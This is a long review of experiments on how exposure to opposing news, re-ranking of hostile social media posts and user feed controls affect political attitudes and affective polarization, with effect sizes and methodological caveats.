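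The Washington Examiner's *All the news that partisans want to watch* reports that three days after the payments stopped, the CNN group was 7 percentage points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had handled COVID-19 better than the US. They rated Trump 3 degrees lower on a feeling thermometer. But they didn't trust Joe Biden any more than the control group did, and the experiment had no effect on how people voted. Their attitudes on policing, race and climate change were also largely the same, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022).

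Watching CNN therefore changed participants' beliefs and some of their policy views, and lowered their opinion of their own party's politicians. But it did not reduce affective polarization (hostility between the parties), according to the review of earlier experiments in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025). Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions.

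### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Critics worry that YouTube's recommendations draw people toward one political side and then toward that side's extremes. Outside researchers can't alter YouTube's algorithm, so Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a similar site with real YouTube videos for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total.

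In the first three experiments, participants started with an assigned video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations were on the same side as the last video in the balanced version, and three were in the slanted version, with the rest on the opposing side. Liberals and conservatives started with a video they were likely to agree with, while moderates got a liberal or a conservative one at random. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and a survey followed immediately.

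The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly moved their attitudes. Liberals' choices were 6 percentage points more liberal than under balanced recommendations, and conservatives' choices were 12 points less liberal. In the minimum-wage experiment with participants from the polling company YouGov, slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05 points. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to a fifth of the participants moving one step on every five-point question, which is not trivial for a single session. But neither effect appeared in the experiment on the same issue with participants from an online work platform. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect on affective polarization in any of the experiments.

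The slanted system was weak because its recommendations depended on the last video, so one click on an opposing video made the next set favor the opposing side. A difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices is only a quarter to half of one video per person. Liu and colleagues did detect an effect when the difference in viewing was larger. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative on the issue than moderates who started with a liberal one.

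The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. The researchers gave 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, either constant or increasing in extremity. The increase made no detectable difference. They also found no sign of such escalation in the real recommendations they collected from YouTube, where extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. These recommendations were not personalized to a user's history, though, and no experiment this short can show what years of watching would do.

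### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears when feelings toward parties and policy views are kept apart.

| Experiment | Change and length | Feelings toward parties | Policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts, 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Bail and colleagues | 24 opposing tweets a day, 1 month | Not the outcome tested | Republicans more conservative; no clear change for Democrats |
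| Levy | Offer of opposing news outlets, about 2 months | Slightly less negative toward the other party | No detectable change |
| Broockman and Kalla | 5.8 hours of CNN a week, 4 weeks | Cooler toward Trump; no fall in affective polarization | Some movement on topics CNN covered, gone after 2 months |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted recommendations, about 23 minutes | No consistent change | Two small shifts in one experiment |

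The effect on feelings that Levy found, 0.03 SD, is not far from Nyhan and colleagues' null result. It is only a little larger than 0.019 SD, the smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues say they could reliably detect. Levy's result may also be fragile. Bowles and colleagues cite a similar experiment from 2021, led by Andrew Guess, that found no effect on feelings or opinions, although only a very large experiment would reliably detect an effect as small as Levy's.

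The amount of political material also varied widely. Politics made up 13.5% of the usual feed in Guess and colleagues' experiment on the chronological feed. If the share was the same in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, they removed about seven like-minded political posts a day and added about two from opponents. Bail and colleagues' bots posted 24 times a day, presumably almost always about politics, and Broockman and Kalla's viewers watched more than 20 hours of CNN over the month. It isn't surprising that changing a few posts a day in a mostly nonpolitical feed had less effect.

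Television may have helped too, because an hour-long program can explain a story that a post only mentions. But the quizzes make it hard to separate the effect of the medium from the effect of paying attention, since people paid to remember what they saw on CNN were probably more attentive than people scrolling through a feed. The payments also brought in people who would never have watched otherwise. Researchers have used other designs to compare media that people choose with media assigned to them.

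Another possible reason is the content of the opposing sources. Many of the accounts behind Bail and colleagues' bots belonged to politicians and advocates, who mostly argue for their own side, while Levy's participants followed news outlets. CNN's evening programs contained plenty of opinion, but they also covered events that Fox mostly left out, such as Trump's mistakes in handling the pandemic. Broockman and Kalla call this selective reporting *partisan coverage filtering*. They think CNN changed its new viewers' views by giving them unfamiliar facts, and note that CNN also filtered its coverage, for instance by saying little about Trump's role in agreements between Israel and Arab states. If they are right, opposing sources should have the largest effect on subjects that people's usual sources don't cover. This fits their results, since viewers changed their views on COVID-19 and voting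 by mail but barely changed them on race and policing, which Fox was already covering heavily.

Some other evidence suggests that the type of material matters. In three survey experiments, *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* (2021) tested whether people dislike the other party's news outlets partly because they have a false idea of them. Seeing nonpolitical content from those outlets improved people's opinions of them. However, none of the experiments in the table randomly assigned people to see either argument or reporting from the same side. The Twitter and CNN experiments also differed in year, payment, audience and medium, so the type of material is a plausible but unproven explanation. Researchers have since tested rankings that target hostile posts from either side.

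### Does hearing from opponents backfire?

The Twitter experiment is the best-known evidence for a *backfire effect*, in which exposure to opposing views strengthens people's existing views. The usual explanation is *motivated reasoning*, where people look for counterarguments when they read something that threatens their beliefs. After a month of doing this, they may be more convinced than before. Bail and colleagues expected this to affect conservatives more than liberals.

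Their result for Republicans is hard to dismiss as chance, since a difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the bot had no effect. The evidence that the two parties reacted differently is weaker. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the gap between their reactions at 0.10 points, with a 95% interval that just includes zero.

It is also unclear what the Republicans were reacting to. Bail and colleagues say it could have been seeing more political content of any kind, or a dislike of political elites. They also suggest that some Republicans may have reacted to seeing more messages from women and members of racial minorities, which the liberal bot retweeted. In those cases, an ordinary liberal neighbor or a liberal newspaper might not have produced the same reaction.

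The backfire claim has held up badly as a general rule. Most of Broockman and Kalla's viewers were strong conservatives who disliked CNN and had heard Trump attack it for years, almost exactly the people the claim should apply to, yet the viewers moved toward CNN's account of events. Levy's participants became less hostile to the other party, and Nyhan and colleagues' participants saw more posts from opponents without becoming measurably more polarized. Bail and colleagues themselves mention two studies that failed to reproduce an earlier finding that correcting factual errors can backfire.

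The claim may still be true of the case Bail and colleagues tested, because none of these later experiments regularly added posts from the other party's politicians to people's Twitter feeds.

The length of exposure could matter as well. From 2021 to 2022, Bowles and colleagues ran an experiment with 4,720 people in Türkiye. They asked some participants to follow a news outlet from the other side of the country's politics for seven months, and assigned no outlet to a control group. People with an assigned outlet also received its headlines weekly through an app and could earn rewards in monthly news quizzes. After four months, government critics assigned to pro-government outlets had become somewhat more negative about the ruling party, which looks like backfire. By the end, they had become more positive about the party and were 5 percentage points more likely than the control group to say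 they would vote for it. If American Twitter users react in a similar way, a one-month experiment could detect the initial negative reaction but end before it reverses.

In the same experiment, feelings between the two camps followed the opposite sequence, with affective polarization lower after four months but the reduction gone by the end. Bowles and colleagues could still detect the change in government critics' attitudes toward the ruling party more than a year later. These critics moderated in the sense that they moved toward their opponents' position, but the outlets that moved them were aligned with an increasingly authoritarian government. Participants with weaker partisan views who were assigned to these outlets also became less supportive of democratic principles, by 0.15 SD.

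## Can re-ranking a feed make partisans less hostile?

Two feeds with the same mix of liberal and conservative sources can differ greatly in tone, depending on which posts appear near the top. Ranking by engagement favors angrier posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm amplified expressions of anger in political tweets by 0.75 SD compared with a chronological feed. Two research teams have tried to counteract this on real feeds by moving hostile posts down or constructive posts up. Users did not choose what counted as hostile or constructive. Both teams found that people became slightly less hostile toward the other party, though the evidence from the larger experiment is weaker than its size suggests.

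### Changing a feed without the platform's help

The 2020 experiments on Facebook depended on Meta, which controlled the ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues avoided this dependence by using a browser extension in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains how the extension works.

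When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's servers, which return a ranked list of about 35 items. The extension intercepts this list before it appears on screen and sends the text to the researchers' server. There, a small language model picks out the political posts, and a larger one (GPT-3.5) scores each for hostility. The server reorders the list and returns it, and the page displays the posts as if X had sent them in that order. This took about three seconds when the feed first loaded. The extension also sent the control groups' posts through the server, which returned them in their original order, so the delay can't explain any difference between the groups.

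The method doesn't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. It also starts from posts that X has already selected, so it tests a correction to engagement ranking rather than a feed built from scratch on other principles.

### A week with more or less hostility on X

The larger model checked each political post for eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
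- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
- skepticism of facts that favor the other party's worldview

Piccardi and colleagues took these from a large earlier experiment led by Jan Voelkel and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the intervention, such posts made up a third of the political posts participants saw and 10.6% of everything in their feeds.

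The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the US during the summer of 2024. Everyone kept their normal feed for three days, and the treated groups then had altered feeds for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts down for a random half. Each hostile post dropped by its position times its score times ten, so a post in third place that expressed five of the attitudes fell by 150 places. This cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day to the treated group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. The added posts came from the feeds of other participants on the same political side.

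Nyhan and colleagues had avoided this kind of increase for ethical reasons, but Piccardi and colleagues argued that their experiment created no extra risk because every post they added was already circulating on X.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen less hostility rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who had seen more hostility rated it 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be quite small. But chance is a less likely explanation for the two results together than for either alone, because the two experiments had separate control groups and moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

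Participants also answered short questions inside the feed. Those shown less hostile content reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and those shown more reported increases of about the same size. These emotional effects did not show up in the survey afterward, but the change in feelings toward the other party did.

Surprisingly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of similar size. The added posts may have been unusually influential because the extension chose them from the 100 highest-scoring available posts and placed them where people would see them. The estimates are also so imprecise that the real effects may not be similar.

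### Why this worked when a chronological feed didn't

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello says the result appears to contradict Guess and colleagues' null result for the chronological feed. On the same page, Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the result helps reconcile the evidence, because rankings that change which ideological views people see often have little effect, while this one targeted animosity.

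The numbers support Quattrociocchi's reading. Uncivil posts were already rare on Facebook, so switching to a chronological feed affected less than 2% of posts. Piccardi and colleagues moved nearly 10% out of sight. This comparison is rough because the two teams defined hostility differently. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened, and ran their experiment during an election campaign. A similar ranking would probably have less effect on people who see little politics.

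### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues' Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same basic method for longer and with more people. It began as a contest in which researchers submitted 21 entries and a panel of judges narrowed them down. The team tested three of the winning algorithms and two of its own. The team's two algorithms used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that partly funded the tests of those two.

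Several of the algorithms promote *bridging* content, which appeals to people on opposing sides or helps them understand each other. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook and X had already used the idea, though not in their main feeds. In the Challenge, Diverse Approval used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find a post, and promoted political posts that scored at least 3 with both. Uprank Bridging instead averaged scores for six qualities of a post's writing: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.

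A variant of Uprank Bridging also subtracted points for hostile qualities such as insults, threats and moral outrage. Suppose two comments score 0.6 on all six constructive qualities, but one also scores 0.5 on every hostile quality. Uprank Bridging gives both comments 0.6, while the variant lowers only the hostile one, to 0.1.

Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. The extension changed posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The table shows effects in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less affective polarization in the third column and a worse experience of the platforms in the fourth.

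| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down | −0.042 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 (not significant) | −0.064 |
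| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts up | −0.015 (not significant) | −0.025 (not significant) |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 (not significant) | −0.010 (not significant) |
| All five combined | | −0.027 | −0.038 |

The combined effect of 0.027 SD is for Stray and colleagues' index, which includes comfort with friends from each party as well as the thermometer. On the thermometer alone, the gap shrank by 1.5 degrees. The 95% interval runs from a 3.0-degree decrease to a 0.1-degree increase, so this result is just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

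The two effects that Stray and colleagues compare, their own 1.5 degrees and Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues reported only how warmly people felt toward the other party, while the Challenge's figure also includes how warmly they felt toward their own. About half of the reduction in the Challenge seems to come from people cooling toward their own party, so warmth toward the other party rose by perhaps 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect in Piccardi and colleagues' shorter experiment.

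The Challenge found no significant effect on news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. Small effects are still possible. The interval for knowledge, for example, runs from −0.11 to 0.07 SD, which includes a gain as large as the reduction in polarization. Even Add News, which the team designed to inform people, had no detectable effect on knowledge, and its estimate was slightly negative. Knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among participants who weren't Democrats, but this was one of two dozen subgroup results, some of which would look significant by chance.

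### How firm is the result?

About 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for the week required to be included in the analysis. The final survey in January had 3,739 respondents. The preregistration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), had planned for as many as 12,000.

Nobody's feed changed during the first two weeks, so people who left in the first week can't have been reacting to a new ranking. Their departure makes the sample less typical of social media users, but it doesn't make the treated and control groups different from each other. Later losses could do that, for instance if the people who most disliked a ranking removed the extension. About 53% of both groups completed at least one follow-up survey, and Stray and colleagues found no sign that the treatment changed which kinds of people did so. This makes such a bias less likely, though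 the groups could still differ in traits the researchers didn't measure.

A more serious limit is that the experiment's result pools five rankings. Stray and colleagues planned this before they saw the data, so they did not choose it because it made the findings look good. The pooled result shows whether algorithms designed by informed researchers reduce polarization on average. But a platform would have to choose one algorithm, and the experiment gives little guidance on which. The estimates for individual rankings are too imprecise to tell apart, as Stray acknowledges in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Only the version of Uprank Bridging with penalties had a significant effect, which could mean that penalizing hostility matters more than rewarding constructive posts. Piccardi and colleagues' result makes that plausible,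 but the difference between the two versions could easily be chance.

In *Another algorithm is possible*, the psychologist Tom Stafford finds it striking that all five estimates point toward less polarization, and he suspects that most alternatives to the current algorithms would be an improvement. However, the five estimates are not independent, because they share one control group. If that group happened to become a little more hostile for unrelated reasons, all five rankings would look beneficial.

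Another reason for caution is that the team registered ten primary outcomes. With ten unrelated tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant even if the rankings had no effect. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The published figures imply about 0.02 for polarization and 0.002 for the finding that the new rankings made the platforms less pleasant to use, so only the second would pass. The correction may be too strict for polarization, since four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce it, but that result needs replication.

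The treatment was also small. The extension changed only what participants saw in the browser, where they averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms, while more than half said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. Piccardi and colleagues told their participants to use X daily on the web, and those participants had their feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day. This may be why that experiment had a larger effect despite being shorter. Stray and colleagues expect that re-ranking phone feeds too would reduce polarization further, and that a platform-wide change would add effects through what other people post. Both are plausible, but their experiment could not test them.

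The Challenge adds evidence that the effect can last while a ranking stays in place. By the January survey, the rankings had been running for three to four and a half months, long enough for some of the novelty to wear off. Neither team checked whether the improvement persisted after restoring people's usual feeds.

### What happened to time and enjoyment

A platform is unlikely to adopt a ranking that drives users away. Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, and conclude that reducing polarization doesn't have to reduce engagement. They don't know why X was different. Stafford speculates that X's algorithm had become so infuriating that participants found the alternatives a relief.

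These combined figures probably don't represent all five rankings, because they are nearly identical to those Stray and colleagues give for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five estimates gives smaller changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute. All these changes are small, and Piccardi and colleagues' 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent on X or in how often people liked and reshared posts.

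Apart from time spent, the study measured people's experience by asking whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes produced most of the decline in experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that posts which contradict people's assumptions can be unpleasant. Both algorithms also added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed some posts to make room. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic only reordered existing posts. It reduced polarization by about as much as Add News without significantly harming people's experience, so it is the more attractive candidate for further testing.

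### Who decides what counts as hostile?

Choosing which political posts to move down is a political decision. One of Piccardi and colleagues' eight categories is "opposition to cooperation between the parties", but an activist who urges senators to reject a compromise on abortion may simply be standing up for what she believes. The Challenge's definition of moral outrage covers anger at people who seem to violate the author's ethical values, which describes much ordinary protest. Ranking such posts lower could favor people who are content with things as they are.

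Requiring four of the eight attitudes gives some protection, because opposing a compromise isn't enough by itself to lower a post's rank. But the model flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% in Democrats'. The gap could reflect what X was showing each group, or a bias in the model or the definitions. Either way, a platform using this ranking would rearrange the political posts in Republicans' feeds more. The effect on attitudes did not detectably differ by party, but that doesn't settle whether the ranking treated both sides' posts fairly. The model also agrees with trained human raters about as well as they agree with each other, but this doesn't settle the question either, because people can apply a bad definition consistently.

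Scores can also measure the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues dropped a score for "nuance" after discovering that it mostly measured comment length, and they never systematically checked the score that predicted whether a post would appeal to both parties.

Stray and colleagues accept that designing algorithms to change attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. They reply that they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus, and that they judged the results by measures other researchers had already established. Piccardi and colleagues answer that platforms already intervene in people's feeds. They also kept the hostile posts in the feed, where anyone who scrolled far enough could see them. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they were careful not to remove anything because of possible concerns about censorship.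 Two of the Challenge's rankings did replace political posts.

These replies are only partly convincing. Engagement ranking also has political effects, so leaving it alone isn't neutral, but this doesn't show that researchers or a platform's engineers should choose its replacement. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a panel made up mostly of academics judged the entries partly on "desirability", which the contest's *Frequently Asked Questions* define as whether the change seems like a good idea. Narrowing the thermometer gap is a clear benefit only if hostility between parties does harm. Stray and colleagues believe it does, but they acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence linking it to support for political violence or undemocratic norms. Their own experiment reduced polarization slightly but did not reduce support for violence.

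Designers can at least state their choices openly. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) compares two ways of ranking YouTube videos with the same language model. In one, the model ranks videos by how well they fit a user's history. In the other, it is also instructed to diversify the videos ideologically and demote conspiratorial and extremist ones. Anyone can read such instructions and object to them, and the comparison shows how much they reduce the fit to the user's tastes.

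Letting users decide would address more of the objection. The Challenge's organizers liked that idea but focused on finding good defaults because they expected most people not to use controls. Several of them are now building feeds that Bluesky users could choose. But the people who choose a calmer feed may not be the ones who see the most hostility.

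## What do people choose when they control their own political feed?

Sunstein feared that people who could design their own news would fill it with their own side's views. Experiments that let people control their feeds only partly support this. Facebook users who saw a balanced list of news outlets added some from the other side. But a simulated Twitter timeline built from the tweets people said they wanted was calmer and possibly more like-minded. Few people used any control without a prompt.

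### One click to follow or unfollow

In a five-week experiment in early 2025, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (*Frictions in News Consumption*, 2025) gave Facebook users an easy way to revise the list of news outlets they followed. They recruited 3,411 people in the US through ads that didn't say what the study was about. All already followed at least one news page, and as a group they were older, more educated and more Democratic than US adults. About a week after a first survey, 2,186 returned, and the researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the tool or to a control group.

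Participants followed about six news pages each, and most had not planned which ones. 72% said they usually followed a page after someone shared its content or Facebook recommended it, while 28% said they usually searched for it. Only 16% considered how a new page would complement the ones they already followed.

Participants also marked their ideal mix of news on a chart of slant and reliability. Braghieri and colleagues scored each outlet's slant from −1 (left) to 1 (right), based on the politics of the Facebook users who share its articles. Reliability scores, from 0 to 100, came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites' journalistic standards. The slant of people's lists differed from their ideal by an average of 0.38 points, about the distance between MSNBC and the New York Times. People generally wanted less slant and more reliability than they had, though more conservative people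 still placed their ideal further to the right.

One part of the tool showed people 12 outlets they didn't follow, from across the political spectrum and all of medium or high reliability. The other part showed up to 12 outlets they already followed. People could click next to an outlet's name to follow or unfollow it on their real account. The table uses figures from the paper's August 2025 version to show how people's lists changed compared with the control group. Slant here means how far a list's average is from zero in either direction.

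| One-click tool | Information about outlets | Change in slant (0 to 1) | Change in reliability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | −0.055 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Yes | Slant | −0.048 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Yes | Reliability | −0.068 | +2.5 |
| No | Reliability | No detectable change | No detectable change |

In the group that got the tool and no information, 73% of people changed their list. Across the three groups with the tool, the slant of people's lists fell by 0.24 SD on average, about half the difference between partisans and independents in the study. Both Democrats' and Republicans' lists became less slanted. Four weeks later, people got the tool again, and by the end of that session they had dropped only 5% of the outlets they had added.

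People's lists on Facebook became less slanted mostly because they included a larger share of outlets from the other side, not because people exchanged partisan outlets for neutral ones. That share almost tripled, while the average partisanship of individual outlets did not fall significantly. For example, suppose a liberal follows two outlets with slants of −0.6 and −0.4, for an average of −0.5. Adding a conservative outlet at 0.5 moves the average to about −0.17, so the list counts as much less slanted, even though its outlets are, on average, just as partisan as before.

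The reliability of people's lists improved only when they saw ratings, probably because they already had a fair idea of their lists' slant but not of their reliability. The correlation between perceived and actual slant was 0.61, but for reliability it was below 0.2. Many people underestimated the reliability of the outlets they followed, but 31% of those with unreliable lists thought their lists were highly reliable, a mistake that better tools for following outlets would not correct.

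### Were people trying to look good?

Participants who know that researchers can see their choices may follow a respected newspaper to make a good impression. Braghieri and colleagues tested this with another group. Before the group used the tool with reliability ratings, the researchers said they would no longer collect data on which pages people followed. They gave up their access to the accounts and showed people how to verify this. At the end of the experiment, they unexpectedly asked for access again, and about 99% agreed, so the researchers could see which pages people had followed in the meantime.

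The reliability of this group's lists still rose significantly. The increase was slightly, but not significantly, smaller than in the group that knew researchers could see its choices. Some evidence suggests that dropout differed between this group and the control group, which slightly weakens the comparison. Even so, a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

People also read some of what they followed. Some participants had installed a browser extension that recorded their visits to news sites. Among them, following an outlet because of the tool raised the chance of visiting its site over the next month by 10.7 percentage points, more than doubling it. This estimate assumes that the tool affected visits only by getting people to follow outlets, so it is too high if seeing an outlet's name also reminded people to visit its site. On the other hand, the extension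 missed everything people read on their phones.

### How much did the menu matter?

The tool gave people a balanced menu of outlets and let them choose from it. To separate the effects of the menu and the choice, Braghieri and colleagues simulated what would have happened if each person had added the same number of outlets at random. Random additions would have closed 9% of the gap between the slant of people's lists and their stated ideal, compared with 11% for the real choices of people who saw slant information. For reliability, random additions would have closed 6% of the gap, compared with 11% for the real choices of people who saw reliability ratings.

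Braghieri and colleagues conclude that both the menu and people's choices from it mattered. Their figures suggest, however, that the menu accounted for most of the change in slant. Adding almost anything from a menu that covers the whole political spectrum will usually make a left-leaning list more balanced. Deliberate choice had a larger effect on reliability than on slant.

People rarely followed outlets that the tool didn't offer. They followed 17% of the outlets it offered, but only 0.1% of the other outlets in the researchers' dataset over the following weeks. If the tool had offered mostly like-minded outlets, it would probably have made people's lists more one-sided, and it could just as easily have been described as user control.

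Most of the gap between people's lists and their ideals also remained. People may exaggerate in surveys how much balance they want, or a dozen suggestions may be too few to rebuild a list, especially since only 20% of participants unfollowed anything. Braghieri and colleagues favor the view that people do want more balance, and cite a separate experiment in which people who could customize the language of their news chose neutral over slanted framing.

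### Sliders that work in both directions

A slider lets people ask for more partisan news as easily as less. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* with 102 US voters recruited from an online work platform in late 2021. Participants first gave their opinions on 11 topics, such as abortion and taxes, and said how much each one interested them. A recommendation system used their answers to choose political articles for them. Participants voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour, and the system adjusted its recommendations after every vote.

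Half of the participants also had two sliders for each topic. One set the average slant of the recommended articles on that topic, and the other set how many there would be. A participant could, for example, keep reading liberal articles on abortion while choosing more conservative ones on taxes. The system opened the slider page after every five articles, so people didn't have to remember that it existed.

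The researchers measured extremeness as the average distance from the political center, on a scale from 0 to 2, of the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each person. Results depended on where people started:

| Initial recommendations | Change with sliders | Difference from people without sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | +0.28 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.31 |
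| Most extreme third | −0.40 | −0.39 |

People with fairly or very partisan recommendations tended to move toward the center, while people with mild ones tended to move away from it. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues suggest that users may be looking for a "sweet spot" in between. The evidence is weak, because each third contained only 34 people, divided between the two versions. All three differences in the last column pass the usual 5% threshold, but none passes the stricter one the researchers give to allow for multiple tests.

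Political diversity also fell. The researchers measured it on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how evenly the recommendations were spread over five positions from extreme liberal to extreme conservative. It fell by 0.17 for people with sliders and 0.16 for people without them. The sliders therefore neither caused nor prevented the overall decline, which more likely came from the voting that both groups did.

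A feed can become less extreme and less varied at the same time. If someone whose feed mixes extreme liberal, moderate liberal and centrist articles asks for the center on every topic, the feed loses both its extreme articles and its variety. Each slider set the average slant for a topic, so users couldn't ask for a wide range of views on taxes, for example. On Facebook, by contrast, lists became less slanted because people added variety.

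People also misjudged how varied their news was. Participants without sliders agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives, but they agreed much less after seeing a chart of the articles' actual slant. Users who think their feed is varied have little reason to ask for more variety.

### Choosing one post at a time

A platform could also ask users which posts they want and rank by the answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this in their 2023 audit of Twitter. They asked each user about roughly 20 tweets, half from the ranked timeline, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. They then built a hypothetical timeline from the tweets each user valued most.

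Twitter's own algorithm did badly by this standard, because users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. The hypothetical timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility toward political opponents. However, Milli and colleagues report that ranking this way could reinforce like-minded content.

A more like-minded timeline would be roughly the opposite of what people chose on Facebook. One possible reason is that the Facebook menu consisted of reasonably reliable news outlets, while half of the Twitter sample came from a ranking that favored hostile posts. People may be willing to read the other side's news outlets but not want to see its hostile posts.

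People's choices may also depend on whether they compare posts two at a time or see the whole list. Someone might want a fifth of the political posts in their feed to come from opponents, yet prefer the like-minded post in nearly every comparison. A system that ranks posts by those comparisons would remove the opposing posts the user wanted. A tool that shows the whole list makes it easier to see what is missing. No experiment has compared the two methods using the same material, so these explanations remain guesses.

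The simulation is also limited because it was an exploratory analysis, the pool of tweets was tiny, and nobody used the resulting timeline. Still, many platforms already include predicted survey answers in their rankings, according to a workshop with experts from seven platforms that Milli and colleagues cite. Engagement remains the main factor. A platform that gave the survey answers more weight would need to check whether its feeds were becoming more one-sided.

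### When a filter raises expectations

Giving people a control over their feed can change how they judge it, even if the posts stay the same. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, showed people posts from a fictional platform and gave half of them the option to filter out toxic political content. Everyone rated the same posts, so a change in content can't explain any difference in the ratings.

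People who were given the option to filter posts were more satisfied with the platform. But those who chose to filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people without the option did. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive content gave higher hostility ratings than those who saw a mix of positive and negative content.

Alqabandi and colleagues think choice raises people's expectations. Someone who has asked for a feed without toxicity may judge the remaining posts more critically, or rate them harshly to "train" the algorithm. The satisfaction result is the more reliable of the two because it compares randomly assigned groups. People who wanted the filter selected themselves, and they may be more sensitive to hostility in ways that comparing them with similar people did not capture.

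On a real platform, a filter would also remove some hostile posts, which could outweigh the effect of the higher expectations. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that a filter people switch on will have the same effect as a ranking researchers apply for them. Piccardi and colleagues' participants on X became slightly warmer toward the other party when the researchers moved hostile posts down, but they had not asked for a calmer feed.

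### Who uses the controls?

In all of these experiments, the researchers presented the choice directly to people. When no one does that, use can fall almost to zero. The Facebook users who saw reliability ratings but didn't get the one-click tool could still have searched for and followed any outlet in a few seconds. They added an average of 0.09 outlets during the experiment, compared with 2.02 among people who had both. This difference is the best evidence that people who don't use a control aren't necessarily content with their feed.

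Prompts made a similar difference in a much smaller study of YouTube Shorts. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, gave 15 people a browser extension that let them describe what they wanted to see or avoid. For one group, the extension also asked questions and suggested changes while they scrolled. Over ten days, this group revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times per person, compared with 0.14 times in the group without prompts, equivalent to one revision among seven people. People without prompts were also more likely to forget that the tool existed. By the researchers' measure, 49% of the videos in the prompted group's feeds were ones people wanted to see, compared with 20% in the other group's.

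A simple switch may attract more people than a tool that needs regular attention. About a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had already chosen the chronological feed, whereas Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of users build their own feeds on platforms that allow it. Using a feed that someone else has built is easier. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky users can choose from tens of thousands of these custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users.

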